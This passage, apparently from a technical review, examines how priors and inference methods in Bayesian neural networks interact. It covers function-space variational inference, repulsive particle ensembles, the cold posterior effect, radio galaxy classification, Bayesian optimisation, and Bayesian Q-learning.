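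An algorithm that evaluates the functions at 100 points won't run into this infinity when the network has a million weights. The number it computes is finite, but it depends on how many points the algorithm uses and where they are, and it has no finite limit as points are added. The practical results may still be good, but they come from a particular choice of points, not from approximating a well-defined posterior.

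Tim Rudner and colleagues avoid the infinity in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) by taking the prior over functions from a distribution over the weights of the same network. The divergence over functions is then no larger than the one over weights, which is finite. To compute it, they replace the network by its linear approximation around the average weights m:

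f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x)(w − m)

where J(x) holds the slope of the output with respect to each weight. A linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian, so the divergence at any chosen inputs has a formula. They report strong accuracy and uncertainty estimates, including on a medical diagnosis task. The price is that users can no longer choose any Gaussian process they like as the prior.

Tristan Cinquin and Robert Bamler (2025) keep the Gaussian process prior and change the divergence. They also linearise the network, and they add a small constant γ to the variances of both distributions before comparing them, as if each function value carried a little independent noise. In the constant-function example, the divergence at two inputs becomes finite:

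| Added variance γ | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 |
| 0.000001 | 6.1 |
| 0 | infinite |

The repaired objective can be optimised, but the strength of the prior now depends on γ, and the solution no longer approximates the Bayesian posterior in the usual sense. In their experiments, networks trained this way took on the smoothness specified by the Gaussian process, and their uncertainty estimates were competitive with those of other Bayesian methods. The regression problems were synthetic or small, so it isn't clear how much the method would improve large classifiers.

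Measuring the divergence over functions also does not correct a poor family of approximations. Odgers and colleagues note that in linear regression each setting of the weights gives a different function, so the divergence over functions equals the divergence over weights. Both objectives therefore give the same mean-field approximation, which overestimates the variance at the training inputs.

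## Experiments that vary the prior and the inference method together

Most experiments on Bayesian neural networks vary either the prior or the inference method and keep the other fixed, so their results may hold only for the fixed choice. Suppose a new prior cuts a sampler's test error from 10% to 7% but leaves the error of mean-field inference at 15%. An experiment that compares the priors using only mean-field inference will find no difference between them. An experiment that compares the inference methods using only the old prior will find that mean-field inference adds five percentage points of error, when it adds eight with the new prior. A crossed design avoids both mistakes by running every prior with every method.

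Cheng and colleagues varied both the prior and the inference method to study the cold posterior effect. They reasoned that if the prior is the main cause, replacing the usual Gaussian prior should change the effect under every method. If the approximation is the main cause, the effect should vary between methods even with the same prior. Four of their seven inference methods are particle methods, which train several networks together and make them influence one another.

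### Networks that repel each other

A deep ensemble trains each network alone, so nothing stops two of them from reaching the same solution. Particle methods add a force that pushes the networks apart. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, move the weights wᵢ of network i at each step by a small multiple of

∇log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where ∇ is the slope with respect to wᵢ and k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h) measures how close two networks are. The first term pulls the network towards settings with high posterior probability, as in an ordinary ensemble. The fraction estimates how steeply the density of networks rises around wᵢ, so subtracting it pushes the network away from crowded places. The two terms cancel when the networks are spread out in the same way as the posterior. With infinitely many networks, the method converges to the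 exact posterior, which a deep ensemble does not. It is called Wasserstein gradient descent, or WGD.

With few networks, the ensemble matches the posterior only roughly. For example, if the posterior over one weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, two networks trained with h = 1 both settle at 0 without repulsion. With repulsion, they settle at about −0.52 and 0.52, so their spread is around half the posterior's. Cooling the posterior to temperature T multiplies the pull toward 0 by 1/T but leaves the repulsion unchanged. In this example, both networks return to 0 at any temperature below 0.5. A very cold version of WGD is therefore close to an ordinary deep ensemble.

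Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), an older particle method, moves each network along a weighted average of all the networks' gradients, giving nearby networks the most weight. It also adds a similar repulsion. D'Angelo and Fortuin argue that averaging the gradients can move a network in the wrong direction when the posterior has many peaks, because the gradient of a network near one peak may be wrong for a network near another.

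Repulsion between weights can also fail to make the networks' predictions differ, since two networks with very different weights may compute the same function. Both methods therefore have a function-space version. This version runs every network on a batch of training inputs, computes how each network's outputs should change to fit the labels and differ from the other networks' outputs, and then converts that change into a weight update.

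On a one-dimensional regression problem, the function-space methods came close to HMC, including in the gap between two clusters of data. Deep ensembles and the weight-space methods were too confident in that gap. The function-space methods' advantage was much less clear on images.

| Method | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Negative log-likelihood, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Negative log-likelihood, CIFAR-10 |
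|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 91.1% | 0.129 | 85.6% | 0.277 |
| SVGD, weight space | 91.1% | 0.127 | 85.1% | 0.287 |
| SVGD, function space | 89.9% | 0.150 | 84.5% | 0.292 |
| WGD, weight space | 91.2% | 0.128 | 85.9% | 0.276 |
| WGD, function space | 91.3% | 0.125 | 84.9% | 0.282 |

On CIFAR-10, the function-space version of WGD was less accurate than deep ensembles, although D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods are more accurate. The largest accuracy gain from repulsion in the table is about 35 test images in 10,000. On these benchmarks, most of the benefit of a particle method seems to come from having several networks.

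### Seven methods and four priors

Cheng and colleagues tested these four particle methods, the linearised Laplace approximation and two forms of mean-field inference, Bayes by Backprop (the standard version, from 2015) and IVON. The priors on the weights were Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy, and the last three have heavier tails than the Gaussian. (The Laplace prior is unrelated to the Laplace approximation.) The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all without data augmentation. Cheng and colleagues cooled the likelihood and the prior together, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001, and ran each setting with three random seeds. The baseline was a network trained by SGD with weight decay.

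For every combination of method, dataset, prior and temperature, the experiments tested between 8 and 18 training settings, which varied the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size. The setting with the best validation accuracy was kept. Each prior's settings, such as its width, stayed fixed.

The choice of prior had little effect. Within each method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped across the whole temperature range, and no prior had a consistent advantage. The other metrics also differed little between priors, except in a few cases such as WGD on Fashion-MNIST, and even there the gaps were much smaller than those between methods.

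| Inference method | Effect of cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field (Bayes by Backprop, IVON) | Large improvement | Weakest, even at the best temperature |
| Linearised Laplace approximation | Depends on the metric and dataset | Good negative log-likelihood, poor calibration, accuracy only a little above mean-field |
| Particle methods, weight space | Little change | Often matches or beats SGD |
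| Particle methods, function space | Slight improvement | Often matches or beats SGD |

Cheng and colleagues think mean-field methods benefit from cooling because they overestimate predictive variance, as Odgers and colleagues had shown for linear regression. For the weight-space particle methods, they suspect the networks compute similar functions, which leaves little spread for the temperature to change. They advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, and only then consider switching between simple priors.

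This is good evidence that the size of the cold posterior effect depends on the approximation, because the network, data and prior were the same within each comparison. Data augmentation, a common explanation for the effect, can't account for the differences because none was used. The evidence about which method is best is weaker. Shen and colleagues had trained IVON to match or beat SGD on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so its poor results here may partly reflect the small tuning budget. Choosing settings by accuracy also favours some metrics over others, and Cheng and colleagues attribute odd spikes in the Laplace approximation's likelihood and calibration curves to this. They did not include a plain deep ensemble, so their results don't show whether repulsion helped.

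The larger gap is that none of the seven methods is a near-exact sampler. Without one, the experiment can't show whether the particle methods did well because they were closer to the posterior, or how the four priors would perform under accurate inference.

### Does a crude approximation hide the prior?

Cheng and colleagues note that their result differs from those of the sampling experiments in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, where some priors did matter. That paper had suggested that mean-field inference is too crude for the prior to influence it much, which would explain the difference.

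If the data don't constrain a weight, its exact posterior is the same as its prior. Under a Laplace prior with variance 1, about one such weight in 1,200 will be more than 5 away from zero. Mean-field inference approximates this posterior with a Gaussian, and the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence has a standard deviation of 0.89 and puts only about one weight in 59 million that far out. Under a Gaussian prior with the same variance, the fitted standard deviation would be 1, so switching to the Laplace prior narrows the approximation by 11% without giving it heavier tails.

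Particle methods have no such restriction on shape, but they use very few networks compared with the number of weights. Each network also trains towards a peak of the posterior, where the prior does little more than set the form of weight decay. The Laplace approximation depends on the curvature at a peak, and the Laplace prior has a kink at zero and no curvature elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues ran the Laplace approximation only with priors whose curvature their software could calculate, so they did not test it with every prior.

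The explanation is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues' experiment is not strong evidence for it, because accurate sampling might have given the same result. Izmailov and colleagues, using HMC, had found little difference between simple families of prior, and heavy-tailed priors had hardly affected small convolutional networks sampled at T = 1. The priors that clearly helped under sampling were those with heavy tails in fully connected networks, correlations within convolutional filters, or a random scale for each layer. Cheng and colleagues tested none of these cases, because they used only convolutional networks with independent weights and fixed scales.

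Two comparisons support the explanation more directly. At low temperatures, Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors did worse than Gaussian ones in sampled convolutional networks, while Cheng and colleagues found that the priors performed similarly. On CIFAR-10, a correlated prior improved a ResNet-20 when its posterior was sampled, but made almost no difference to the same network under mean-field inference. The second comparison is closer to like for like, but the two methods differed in more than how accurately they approximate the posterior. In the mean-field runs, the temperature multiplied only the KL term, so using the same temperature did not necessarily give both methods the same target posterior.

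### Radio galaxies

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (Mohan and Scaife, 2024) compared several approximations with HMC on the task of sorting galaxies into two types by the shape of their jets in radio telescope images. The model was a convolutional network with 232,444 weights, and there were only 584 training images and 104 test images. HMC took 170 hours on two graphics processors, while variational inference took 40 minutes on one.

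At T = 1, HMC predicted well and showed no cold posterior effect. Variational inference, with or without augmentation, needed a temperature of 0.01 or lower. The table gives the variational results at T = 0.01.

| Method | Test error | Uncertainty calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 6.2% | 12.7 |
| HMC, with rotated images | 4.2% | 14.8 |
| Variational inference, cooled | 3.8% | 12.3 |
| Variational inference, cooled, with rotated images | 3.9% | 12.8 |
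| Laplace approximation, last layer only | 8.9% | 23.8 |
| Dropout (random units switched off at prediction) | 7.9% | 25.8 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 7.7% | 24.4 |

HMC's good results at T = 1 suggest that the approximation, not the model, caused the need for cooling. The best standard deviation for the Gaussian prior was 0.1 for HMC, 0.01 for variational inference, and between 0.03 and 0.04 for the Laplace approximation. Tuning the prior with variational inference and then using it for HMC would therefore have given worse results than tuning it for HMC. Changing the prior's family mattered less than changing its width. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a Laplace prior did not significantly improve variational inference.

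These methods therefore did not share one prior, which weakens the comparison a little. The test set is also so small that one galaxy changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, and the gap between HMC with rotated images and cooled variational inference is less than one galaxy. HMC's accuracy is also uncertain. Each trajectory had 50 steps of size 0.0001, for a total length of 0.005. The rule that Izmailov and colleagues used would give a length of about 0.16 for this prior. Successive samples were therefore nearly identical, and Mohan and Scaife kept only every thousandth sample. They ran two chains and checked R-hat only for the weights of the last layer.

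HMC was also the best method for detecting unfamiliar images, which the table does not show. Each image was scored for how unfamiliar it was to the network, using galaxies from a newer radio telescope and optical photographs of galaxies. Only HMC's scores clearly separated both sets from the original test images, even though cooled variational inference had the lowest test error.

### Bayesian optimisation

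Bayesian optimisation searches for the input that maximises a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the settings for manufacturing a material that soaks up oil spills. After each round of experiments, a model fits the results so far and predicts the outcome of untried settings. The next experiments test settings whose predicted outcome is high or very uncertain. An overconfident model stops exploring too early, so the quality of its uncertainty directly affects the result.

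In *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) compared HMC, stochastic gradient HMC, deep ensembles of five networks and the linearised Laplace approximation. They used fully connected networks and ran ten trials on each of six synthetic and six realistic problems. At each round, they chose among three prior variances and about three noise levels by holding out a fifth of the data. They also tested ordinary Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks, both of which allow exact inference.

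HMC was generally the best approximation for finite networks. Deep ensembles did surprisingly badly, and on some problems stopped improving well short of the best result. Li and colleagues traced this to the small datasets, which rarely exceed about 600 points. With so little data, networks trained from different random starts end up with similar weights, so the ensemble can become more confident as the dataset shrinks. Ensembles improved greatly when the search ran longer. An ensemble can therefore be a poor approximation with 50 experiments even if it is close to HMC with 50,000 images.

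The prior also mattered on three synthetic problems with HMC, where wider priors and lower noise levels tended to do best. A prior that was too narrow made the uncertainty between data points collapse. In image classification with HMC, by contrast, the prior's width had made little difference unless it was very small. Li and colleagues then searched 200 HMC configurations for each of three problems, varying the network size, activation function, prior variance and noise variance. The search hardly changed the results on a mobile-network problem, but on a pest-control problem it made HMC better than the Gaussian process. Because the search also varied the architecture, that gain can't be credited to the prior alone.

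Comparing Gaussian processes with infinitely wide networks isolates the effect of the prior better, since neither needs approximate inference. Li and colleagues estimated the log evidence (higher is better) for the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local peaks.

| Number of inputs | Gaussian process | Infinitely wide network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1,464 | −1,824 |
| 20 | −1,657 | −2,070 |
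| 50 | −2,789 | −2,316 |
| 100 | −4,132 | −2,457 |

The Gaussian process assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, which works well with few inputs. With many inputs, the network's prior fits better, and infinitely wide networks found the best solutions on the high-dimensional problems. So the choice of prior over functions can make a large difference with exact inference, and the better prior depends on the problem.

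### Q-learning

The Bayesian Q-learning experiments in *Priors Matter* (2025) vary the prior and the temperature together. Agents with lower temperatures had scored higher, so the researchers looked for a fault in the model. They trained ordinary agents on 18 tasks and found that the hidden-layer weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were much closer to a Laplace distribution. They then tested two new priors on four miniature Atari games. The first was a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation as the old Gaussian. The second used a curve with 11 adjustable parameters for each layer, fitted to the weights from tasks other than the test games.

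The experiments used 30 seeds for each setting and a stochastic gradient sampler with ten chains, without retuning for the new priors. The lack of retuning favoured the Gaussian prior, because the training settings had been tuned for it on one of the games. Even so, the Laplace prior scored significantly higher than the Gaussian at T = 1, and the fitted prior scored higher still. In three of the four games, the fitted prior almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0, where the sampler only searches for the posterior's peak.

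The new priors made little difference at T = 0, where the agent used only a peak of the posterior. The prior therefore mattered mainly when the agent averaged over the posterior or sampled from it. This fits the explanation for Cheng and colleagues' flat results, since their best methods train networks towards peaks. The networks here were also fully connected, the type for which heavy-tailed priors had helped in classification.

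The researchers also changed the likelihood. Q-learning trains a network to reduce the difference between its estimate of an action's value and a second estimate based on the reward received and the value of the next state. Bayesian versions usually assume that these differences follow a Gaussian distribution. Statistical tests rejected that assumption on all 19 tasks examined, and also rejected a logistic distribution. So for each game, the researchers fitted a likelihood to the differences from a trained agent. This would not be possible in normal use because it requires having already solved the task.

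With both the fitted prior and the fitted likelihood, T = 1 beat T = 0 in three of the games, so the cold posterior effect reversed. In the fourth, the agents learned nothing. But all of these agents scored well below those with only a new prior. The fitted likelihood has a very sharp peak, which probably makes it hard to optimise, and this hurt the T = 0 agents most. The cold posterior effect can therefore disappear because the cold version got worse, without T = 1 improving.
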